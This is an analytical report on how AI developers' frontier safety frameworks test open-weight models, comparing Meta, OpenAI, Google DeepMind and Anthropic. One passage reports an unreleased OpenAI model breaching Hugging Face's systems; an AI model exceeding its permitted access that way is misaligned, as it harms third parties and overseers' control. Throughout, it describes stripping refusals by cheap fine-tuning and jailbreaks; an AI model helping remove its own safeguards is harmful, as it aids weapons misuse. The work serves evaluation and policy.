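# How frontier safety frameworks specify evaluations for open-weight releases

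## What changes for testing when a model's weights are published

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI developers set out how they test their most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and what they will do if a test result crosses a set threshold. Testing practice developed largely around models that stay on the developer's own servers. Some developers instead publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and modify. After such an open-weight release, the developer no longer controls how the model is modified or who uses it.

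Open-weight models trail closed models on cyberattack tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarised in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A capability that worries a developer in a closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable one within a year.

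### What stays behind on the server

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a fairly short program combines with the user's text to produce a reply. The weights are set by training, which is expensive, and hold whatever the model has learned. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid the term "open source" for most published models because developers usually release the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because someone can change how a model behaves with the weights alone.

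When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on its machines and every request and answer passes through its systems. This lets the developer add system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the weights. It can filter requests and answers, search logs for patterns of abuse, check who customers are and close accounts. It can also withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

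Publication removes all of these protections. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but users need not switch it on. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can trivially disable such add-ons, but that they can still help against accidents and unskilled abusers. The developer cannot monitor or ban users, because they have no accounts. Taking down the download page slows the model's spread but does not affect existing copies.

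Refusals are different because developers train them into the weights, so a downloaded copy will also decline harmful requests. But users can teach the model to comply again by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. According to the UK AI Security Institute, undoing current defences takes dozens of examples and a few minutes. Researchers who design stronger defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues find that the best fail after several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars to break.

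A model's size offers some protection. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning and running the largest models takes serious computing power and expertise. But they also note that one capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Later users then don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves, though they still have to run the model. Thousands of text models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation.

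Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves a model with less to reveal, and an attacker cannot simply undo this. The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Filtering is not a complete defence, since a user can give the model a textbook and ask questions about it. Tests of a published model therefore have to measure its knowledge and capabilities without safeguards, including those it can gain through inexpensive fine-tuning.

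### The versions a tester can examine

A developer with one model to assess has several versions of it to choose from, and they can give very different results.

The earliest version is the base model, produced by the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to continue text. It already has most of the finished model's knowledge, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. A low score may therefore mean only that the model did not follow the task as intended, though a high score is still a clear warning.

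The helpful-only model comes next. It follows even harmful instructions. A developer can build it from the base model by leaving refusals out of the later training, or can train them out of the finished model. The American company Thinking Machines did the latter before publishing its Inkling models because, according to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, refusal behaviour is not a durable safeguard once the weights are out. For a published model, a helpful-only score is roughly the minimum capability that a tester should assume an attacker will have. It measures what the model can do when it does not refuse and has been taught no new skills.

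The safety-trained model is the version most people would recognise, with its refusals in place. If it scores low, it may lack the knowledge or may have it and decline to share it, and the score alone can't show which. The result is still useful for assessing what ordinary users could get from the model if they download it and change nothing, but it is of little use for assessing what a determined attacker could get.

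Customers of a hosted service use the protected product, which is the safety-trained model with filters and monitoring around it. Testing this version makes sense for that service, but it is the least relevant version to test for an open-weight release because most of what the test measures stays on the server.

Last, testers can do the attacker's work themselves through malicious fine-tuning. They train the model further, both to remove its refusals and to make it better at the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists these as separate techniques. Training for compliance produces a helpful-only model, while training on, for example, worked solutions to laboratory problems can make the model more capable. Thinking Machines calls its Inkling study "adversarial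 fine-tuning", but the training it describes was for compliance, so it belongs with the helpful-only tests.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that tests which only feed inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot fully evaluate the realistic risks of open weights. Tse and colleagues agree that such tests give a lower bound on the worst case, and they credit simulated tampering with "tighter upper bounds". That is somewhat generous, because a fine-tuned test still gives a lower bound, though one closer to the true worst case. Its score records what one team managed with its own data, budget and skill, and a better team might manage more. Attackers also have other tools, such as merging two models or cutting parts out of one, and Casper and colleagues note that trying every combination is infeasible.

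*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a RAND study, proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

### Threshold, test and response

The frameworks get much of their common structure from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations agreed to the commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless something reduces it, assess whether a model has reached them, and explain what they would do if it had. They would deploy a model only if the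 residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, stayed below the threshold, and in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy it at all.

Most frameworks link a threshold, a test and a response. The threshold usually describes a capability the model must not have without extra protection, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The developer tests for that capability. If the result is positive and the model is hosted, the developer normally strengthens the safeguards and releases the model once it judges them good enough.

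Most of the safeguards that would reduce residual risk run on the developer's servers and are lost when the weights are published. A developer planning an open-weight release therefore has few responses if its model crosses the threshold, beyond limiting access or withholding the weights. The Seoul text does not address this problem. It calls for companies to consider how they deploy a model and how people might foreseeably misuse it, which could cover publication, but it mentions weights only twice, both times about protecting proprietary or unreleased ones. Yet the signatories included Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), which had all built much of their reputation on open weights.

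By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds. Seven committed the company to elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capability through prompting, tools or training. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Some of the six routinely released open-weight models.

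*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what a company would decide. A developer that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. The frameworks also keep changing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), a report card on AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited five large developers with fuller frameworks but criticized some for still lacking quantitative thresholds.

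### Three questions to put to a framework

For open weights, three details of a framework matter most.

1. Which version of the model does the developer test?
2. What fine-tuning, if any, do the testers carry out, and is it meant to remove refusals, to add skill, or both?
3. What result permits release?

The third question has several possible answers. A framework can use a fixed capability threshold, or it can use the residual risk after safeguards, which depends on which safeguards the developer counts. It can also use marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. For open weights, Tse and colleagues recommend full release only where the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as published and for the uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants that others may make of it. They recommend staged or restricted access for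 models in a middle zone, and no release for models that cross a red line while the developer re-evaluates them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first two questions. Suppose a framework uses a test of 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions and forbids releasing the weights if the model gets 60% or more right. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the score is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are correct.

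| Version tested (invented numbers) | Questions answered | Correct answers | Score | Result at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained, behind filters | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | Release |
| Safety-trained | 60 | 30 | 15% | Release |
| Helpful-only | 200 | 100 | 50% | Release |
| Fine-tuned by the testers for skill | 200 | 132 | 66% | No release |

The model has the same knowledge in the first three rows. Half of the answers that get through are correct, and only the number of answers changes. Fine-tuning for skill raises the accuracy from 50% to 66%, which puts the model over the threshold. A developer that tested any of the other versions could publish the weights and still comply with its framework. Someone with laboratory textbooks and some rented computing time could then reproduce the last row.

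Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. If the invented framework lowered its threshold to 45%, the helpful-only test would block the release, and no one would need to fine-tune for skill. The safety-trained version would still pass easily, at 15%, so a lower threshold does not help if the developer tests the wrong version. It is also unclear how much lower the threshold should be. The right margin here is the 16 points that fine-tuning adds, which the developer learns by fine-tuning. The result also depends on effort. A half-hearted attempt that added only eight points would have left the model at 58%, below the original threshold, and the developer would have released its weights.

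## What Meta's framework says about open weights

Meta publishes model weights and has a framework with specific promises about them. Meta (2025) issued the first version in February 2025 as the *Frontier AI Framework*. A longer second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced it on 7 April 2026 and added the promise to fine-tune a model before publishing its weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), which announced an open-weight release that October, uses a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

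### The 2025 text

In 2025 Meta sorted models into three risk levels according to how much they would help someone carry out a "threat scenario". A threat scenario is a specific route to a catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills completing the laboratory work for a known biological weapon. A moderate-risk model gave no significant help, and Meta could release it. A high-risk model gave significant help, and Meta labelled that level "Do not release". A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way that Meta could not mitigate in its planned deployment, and Meta would stop developing it.

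Meta defines "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model, which is a demanding standard. If two developers had equally skilled models, an attacker could use either, so on a literal reading neither would qualify. Even a model that did qualify might not stay at the critical level, because Meta could look for further obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe, add them to the framework as new scenarios, and move the model down to high.

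"Do not release" was also not necessarily final. Meta paired it with a measure to reduce the risk to moderate, presumably so that it could then release the model.

Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, but it promised little testing specific to open weights. It said it would prepare "the asset", its word for the tested version, to account for the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, run programs and try again after a failure. Meta could also consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get computing power or laboratory space. It listed fine-tuning as a way to make a model safer, but did not say its testers would use it to bring out dangerous skills. Its listed mitigations also included misuse filters, sanctions screening and blocking by location, which work best while Meta hosts the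 model.

Meta's framework contained no numerical thresholds. Meta said that evaluation science was not yet advanced enough to set definitive ones, and it left the judgement to experts and senior managers.

### Which models the second version covers

The testing rules apply only to what Meta calls "Frontier AI". In the 2025 glossary, Meta limited the term to models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, although its introduction also included models that match them. Under the glossary's definition, an open-weight model slightly behind its closed rivals would have been exempt from these rules.

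Meta rewrote the definition in 2026. A new or substantially modified model now counts if it is reasonably likely to be more capable, in any of the framework's risk areas, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also counts if it is likely to be as capable as a model that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including later stages such as fine-tuning.

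The last criterion alone probably covers few open-weight models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. One with 42 billion active parameters, such as Muse Spark Open, would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning and other late training stages add to the count, but the capability criteria will usually matter more for a model of this kind.

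Under those criteria, a model that Meta plans to publish may not count as Frontier AI if it falls slightly short of a larger one that Meta already hosts and has rated high-risk for biology. A few days of fine-tuning might bring the smaller model level with the larger one, but Meta does not say whether it compares the larger model with the smaller one as it stands or with what an attacker could make from it. The promise to fine-tune before release applies only to Frontier AI, so Meta could decide that a model is exempt before running the test that would show otherwise. Meta can also apply the framework more widely than the definition requires. It evaluated Muse Spark Open under the framework days after announcing the more capable Muse Wonder.

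### How Meta prepares the version it tests

Under version 2, Meta assigns a risk level before it applies safeguards, and "typically" tests a version without them. To avoid underestimating a model, testers may also fine-tune it on relevant information or tasks, or turn it into a helpful-only model. When the model works as an agent, they will give it scaffolding suited to the task and a large token budget. They will also read the transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix.

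Meta makes a firmer promise if it is considering publishing the weights or might offer a fine-tuning API, a service through which customers can train a hosted model further. In either case, it will carry out "domain-specific capability training to attempt to upper bound the capabilities of the model". The two cases are similar, but with an API Meta can still inspect the training data and close accounts.

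Meta now says that it *will* train for capability, which the 2025 text did not commit it to, but only that it *may* train refusals away. The invented example in the previous section shows why both kinds of training matter. Fine-tuning there raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 50% to 66%. If the model had still refused all but 60 of the 200 questions, it would have got about 40 right and scored 20%, far below the 60% threshold. This may not happen in practice, since Meta typically starts from a version without safeguards, but the wording allows it.

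Meta also doesn't specify the number of training examples, the computing budget, the method or the skill of the team, so a month of work on a large cluster and an afternoon with a few hundred examples could both satisfy the sentence. "Attempt to upper bound" is also optimistic, since a fine-tuned score is still a lower bound on what the model can do.

Meta promises a preparedness report for each Frontier AI release, covering the model's severe-risk tests and the reasons for releasing it. The report should describe the elicitation, the time and resources spent, and the access that evaluators had, though Meta may redact trade secrets. Outsiders may therefore be able to judge the testing effort afterwards. Meta gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that requires an updated report, so a hosted model's rating doesn't automatically carry over to its weights.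 Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, for instance, covers that model's deployment within Meta AI, the company's own assistant.

When Meta tests its safeguards for a closed deployment, it considers an attacker who can only send requests to the model but knows the best available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. For open weights, it would also consider an attacker who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. This is the right attacker to assume, and the assumption also matters for the refusal tests.

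Meta is most specific about elicitation in cybersecurity, where each kind of deployment adds to the work.

| Planned deployment | What Meta tests in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Internal use and continued development | The base model |
| Meta's own applications, or an API | The base model, plus scaffolding and relevant tools |
| Published weights, or an API with fine-tuning | All of the above, plus fine-tuning to bring out more capability |

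Meta does not define "base model", which could mean the model after its first stage of training or just the model without extra tools. The ambiguity matters less for an open-weight release, which gets the fullest evaluation. Because the risk level depends on the deployment, the same model could be moderate-risk as a hosted service and high-risk as a download.

Meta sets out no such ladder for chemical and biological risks. It promises elicitation that represents the upper bound of the model and the deployed system, covering both the base model and the planned deployments. It does not mention fine-tuning for skill here, though its general promise presumably still applies, because the passage containing it covers every risk area. Meta also gives no capability score above which a model counts as high-risk in these areas, and says only that it compares results with expert performance where possible.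 This vagueness matters because, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for its Muse Wonder models without safeguards.

Meta tests for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, in two stages. It first gives a model fairly simple tasks, such as software jobs that would take a professional at least two hours, and if the model succeeds, Meta gives it harder and more realistic ones. Meta also offers sample criteria for the model's tendencies, including a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. The tests and criteria are the same for every type of deployment because Meta says loss of control may be about equally likely in all of them, including internal use. But users of an open-weight model can train away its honesty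 as well as its refusals. Meta's planned mitigations also rely heavily on detection and monitoring, which it can't carry out on someone else's computer.

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

The second version also changed what happens when a model reaches one of the upper risk levels.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | **Stop development.** The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate this in the planned deployment. | **Develop with mitigations.** Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate this. |
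| High | **Do not release.** The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario. | **Deploy with mitigations.** Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | **Release.** The model gives no significant uplift. | **Deploy.** The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. |

In its change log, Meta says it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" at both the high and the critical level, but the high level already had a looser standard in 2025, "significant uplift". The larger change is at the critical level, which a model can now reach without being indispensable. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in the outcome. If Meta applies that definition as written, more models should reach the upper levels.

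Meta's response to the two upper risk levels is now softer. It may deploy a model at either level once it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The 2025 text had indicated something similar, so the change is less of a reversal than the labels suggest. Still, Meta's first step after a high rating is now to plan a release, where previously it was to withhold the model.

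This is a residual-risk rule in the previous section's terms, and it works very differently for hosted and published models. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »* reports that Meta added dedicated safety training and system-level classifiers, which work as filters, to Muse Wonder Full. With these in place, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower in every area it assessed and released the model as a hosted service. If Meta published the model's weights, they would not include the classifiers, and users could undo the safety training.

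An open-weight model would find it hard to qualify for "Deploy with mitigations", because its safeguards have to be in the weights and survive further training. Filtering the training data may help. Without such safeguards, a strict reading of the framework would keep a high-risk model's weights unpublished. Meta does not state that conclusion, and its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether the evidence is good enough.

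The planned deployment can affect whether a model is critical. Suppose a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, but filters on Meta's servers would contain the danger. Under Meta's wording, the model would be high-risk as a hosted service but might be critical as a download, because Meta could not mitigate the risk there. If it were critical, the framework would rule out releasing the weights, because it allows deployment at that level only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

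### The 75% line for hacking skill

Version 2 also sets its clearest capability threshold in cybersecurity. Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge has one target, few defences and a short chain of steps, and the model works "unguided", without hints. If the model's probability of succeeding at least once in ten tries ("pass@10") is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta concludes that its risk is moderate or lower.

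A model that reaches 75% in any category goes on to more realistic tests. Until these are complete, Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk for the planned deployment and will not go ahead with it. Results that would confirm the rating include breaking into a corporate-scale network from start to finish, at least once in ten tries, without setting off standard alarms, and producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

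Meta garbled the rule when restating it in its list of escalation steps. The list says that Meta proceeds to the complex challenges if a model "achieves below established thresholds pass@10 ≥ 75%". Read literally, this means that weak models go on to the harder tests. The next two steps make the intended meaning clear, since a model that meets the threshold is provisionally high-risk and one that does not needs no further testing. The wording is almost certainly a drafting error, but an unfortunate one, because that sentence sets the condition for running the realistic tests.

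Pass@10 can make small differences in skill look large. Suppose all the challenges are equally hard and each try is independent. If the model solves a challenge with probability *p* on one try, it fails all ten with probability (1 − *p*)^10, so its score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

| Success on a single try | Pass@10 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 12% | 72% |
| 13% | 75% |
| 20% | 89% |

The threshold corresponds to a success rate of about 12.9% on a single try. A model that succeeds on 10% of single tries looks comfortably safe because its score over multiple tries is ten points below the threshold, but it would reach the threshold if fine-tuning raised its single-try rate by three points. A tester who skipped the fine-tuning, or did it half-heartedly, would rate the model as moderate and never run the realistic tests.

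Real challenges differ in difficulty, which generally lowers pass@10 for a given average success rate. But a small gain can still be enough. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success per try on 70% of the challenges and no chance on the other 30%. If fine-tuning gives it a 6% chance per try on that 30% and changes nothing else, its average success rate on a single try rises only from 14% to 15.8%, but its pass@10 rises from about 62% to about 76%.

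Chance also affects the result when there are few challenges. Suppose a category has ten equally hard challenges, the model gets ten tries at each, and it must solve more than 70% of them, which means at least eight. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would solve about 65% of the challenges on average, but it would still solve eight or more in about 26% of test runs. A model with a 13% chance per try would solve about 75% on average, but it would fall short in about 47% of runs. Testers can reduce this noise with more challenges and more tries, but Meta does not say how many it uses.

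Ten tries is also a low number for someone who has downloaded the weights. A hosting company can limit how often a customer uses its model, but someone with their own copy can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the electricity. A model that succeeds on 2% of its tries scores only 18% on pass@10, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. Extra tries are less useful against a real target than in a self-contained test, though, because failed attempts may alert the defenders or get the attacker blocked.

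The rule is still a useful first filter because the simple challenges take few resources to run, and crossing the threshold leads to more tests but doesn't decide whether Meta can release the model. Meta describes its early evaluations as sensitive detectors of risk. But a model that scores 70% in every category is not obviously harmless, and the rule doesn't require Meta to test it further. The outcome for an open-weight release may therefore depend on a few percentage points in the model's single-try success rate, and Meta has not said how hard its testers must try to elicit them.

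### Refusal rates as a release criterion

For biological risk, version 2 sets example thresholds for the safeguards, whereas for hacking it set one for the model's skill. Meta's criteria for external deployment include refusing or responding safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, an evaluation from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that includes information that could support the development of biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when the model is under attack. Meta says it may raise these figures where the model's capabilities or deployment could increase the risk.

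The figures are fairly permissive even for a hosted model. Out of 100 dangerous questions, the model could give unsafe answers to 20 when asked directly and to 60 under attack. It's unclear whether the 40% minimum for safe answers under attack applies to each attack separately or to the average across all of them. On a hosted service, Meta can at least watch for someone who asks a long series of such questions and close the account.

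The more basic problem for open weights is that users can train away a model's refusals. Meta does not say whether it measures the BioTIER rates before or after fine-tuning. It refers to "a typical adversarial attack portfolio" without defining one, but promises to list and justify the attacks in its preparedness reports.

The framework's 40% threshold can be read in two ways. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta says that safeguards should withstand realistic attacks, and that for open weights it would consider attackers who can train the model further. On that basis, the portfolio of "typical" attacks should include fine-tuning, and a published model should still refuse or respond safely at least 40% of the time after an attacker has fine-tuned it. But "typical" attacks could also mean jailbreaks, the usual way to attack a chatbot, and the 40% would then apply only to the model as published.

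Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses 90% of BioTIER questions as published, 45% under the best jailbreak and 3% after an hour of fine-tuning. It passes under the second reading but fails badly under the first, so the two readings could lead to opposite decisions on the same weights. Most models that depend on refusals would also fail under the first reading, because attackers can remove current defences so quickly.

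Measuring refusals in the published version has some value, because many people will use it unchanged, and some who would ask a dangerous question may not know how to train a model. Meta's framework also lets the company consider the cost of an attack and the attacker's access to computing power. But one person can fine-tune a copy and share it with everyone else. The published version's refusal rate therefore measures protection against careless or casual users, and can't show that a high-risk model has become moderate-risk for the attackers Meta says it considers.

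The criterion would work better if Meta measured it after malicious fine-tuning with a stated budget. A model could then pass because it still refused, which would require a much more durable defence than current ones. It could also pass because it had never learned the dangerous material, if Meta counts a harmless wrong answer as a "safe response", a term Meta does not define. In the second case, the test would measure capability, which matters most once the weights are released.

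The same problem is milder in cybersecurity. Meta promises to check that a deployed model consistently refuses requests for high-risk hacking help. If a model reaches the threshold for dangerous capability, Meta will also test it again with the system-level safeguards available for that deployment, such as classifiers, rate limits and identity checks. Meta could enforce almost none of these safeguards on published weights. More usefully, it says it will consider other forms of deployment that favour defenders, such as access for major software providers. That gives it an alternative to publishing the weights of a model whose refusals it can't rely on.

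Meta still responds to the risks of open weights with safety training. When it released Muse Spark Open, it said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations. This may well improve the published version's refusal rates, but refusal tests on that version can't show whether the improvement lasts after fine-tuning.

### The new name in October 2026

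Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* still used the name Advanced AI Scaling Framework in July 2026. By October, the Muse Spark Open announcement and Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) referred to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Neither announcement says whether this is a third version or a new name for the second, and neither lists any changes.

Accounts of the Muse Wonder model card suggest that Meta kept the main structure of version 2. Help Net Security describes the same three risk areas and the same "high" and "moderate or lower" levels. According to Clubic, Meta still calls the risk high when deploying a model could substantially contribute to a serious threat scenario. Both accounts concern hosted models, however, so they are weak evidence about the parts of version 2 most relevant to open weights. They do not establish whether Meta kept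 the 75% line, the BioTIER figures or the promise of capability training before an open-weight release.

In April, Meta committed to explaining each modification and recording it in the framework's change log. In the Muse Spark Open announcement, Meta states that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", but does not give those thresholds or say whether its testers fine-tuned the model before applying them.

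## What the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks say

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers, and they wrote their frameworks mainly for hosted models. But OpenAI also released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, and Google maintains the smaller open-weight Gemma models. Of the three companies, only OpenAI tells its testers to fine-tune a model whose weights it plans to release. Google DeepMind can accept an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it has no testing rule for such releases. Anthropic discusses weights only as something people might steal or tamper with.

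### The current versions

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at "High" would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

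OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and another, Astra, seemed close to Critical in cybersecurity. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. The rewrite could change any of the rules on open weights described here.

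In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document explaining how it meets Californian and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026). In it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest on the company's version page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, in late July. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without mitigations. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas, for significant but not severe harm.

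Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in November. It differs greatly from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

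The old commitment did not mention open-weight or hosted releases, but it would have applied equally to both. Under the new policy, Anthropic would have to explain an open-weight release in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and its reasons for proceeding. METR compared the companies' policies using version 2.2 of Anthropic's, so its comparison does not reflect the new policy.

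### Which version they test, and whether they fine-tune it

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version | One with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" | Not specified, but the assessment concerns risk "without appropriate mitigations" | Not specified |
| Fine-tuning by testers | "if the weights will be released" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Does a plan to publish weights change the capability test? | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

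OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability an attacker could extract from the model. Testers use the most capable settings and best scaffolding available, with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, which may have to be a separate variant. This version is effectively a helpful-only model, at least on the test questions, though it isn't called one. OpenAI asks for such a version whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

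OpenAI says testers should adjust their methods to the access that attackers are likely to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". This is a fairly soft commitment, because OpenAI uses the word "should" and mentions fine-tuning only as an example. OpenAI also doesn't say what the fine-tuning is for. The phrase makes most sense as a call to train for skill, since the tested version already refuses very little and further training for compliance would achieve almost nothing. OpenAI did train gpt-oss for skill, but the framework doesn't require this or set a minimum for data, computing power or expertise.

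Meta commits to training a model for dangerous capabilities before an open-weight release, but says only that it may remove refusals. OpenAI always calls for removing refusals, but mentions fine-tuning only in parentheses. A developer that combined Meta's commitment on training with OpenAI's requirement on refusals would have a reasonable rule for malicious fine-tuning, though it would still need to specify how much effort is enough.

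OpenAI is also more careful than Meta about what a test can establish. It treats one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model. It says it takes this uncertainty into account and will reassess its evaluations as techniques improve, but it doesn't specify a safety margin. The margin for published weights has to be large enough on the day of release, because a developer can't add filters or withdraw the model after a later reassessment, as it can with a hosted model.

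OpenAI also says in the change log that it has moved away from "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". A low score on such a test may reflect only the model's refusals. OpenAI now measures capability without refusals and assesses each safeguard separately.

OpenAI lists "releasing weights" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under its framework. A change does this only if it makes the earlier reports on the model "no longer reasonably applicable", and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of senior staff, decides unclear cases. A hosted model's rating therefore shouldn't automatically carry over to a copy with released weights.

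OpenAI complicates this in a footnote by saying that versions it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, and quantising means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. These are common steps in preparing an open-weight model. Suppose OpenAI rated a hosted model below High without fine-tuning it, then published a distilled version. That version would seem to need no further measures under the footnote, but the rule on expected access seems to call for a new test with fine-tuning. The second reading seems better because that rule explicitly mentions weight release, but OpenAI should have made an exception for weight release in the footnote.

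OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds little on this point. It repeats that elicitation gives a lower bound, but doesn't mention fine-tuning by testers or models without refusals. It says that OpenAI's mitigations will take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", which is broad enough to include open weights. It also says that monitoring after deployment may deal with harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, better than evaluations beforehand. That is sensible for a hosted chatbot, but evaluations beforehand would matter more for published weights.

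Google DeepMind first assesses what it calls inherent risk, the risk a model would pose without mitigations. This suggests that the tested version should not refuse requests, since refusals are a mitigation, but the company doesn't say so. It says its evaluations use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce an answer. "Other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, but a test with good software tools and no fine-tuning would also fit the description.

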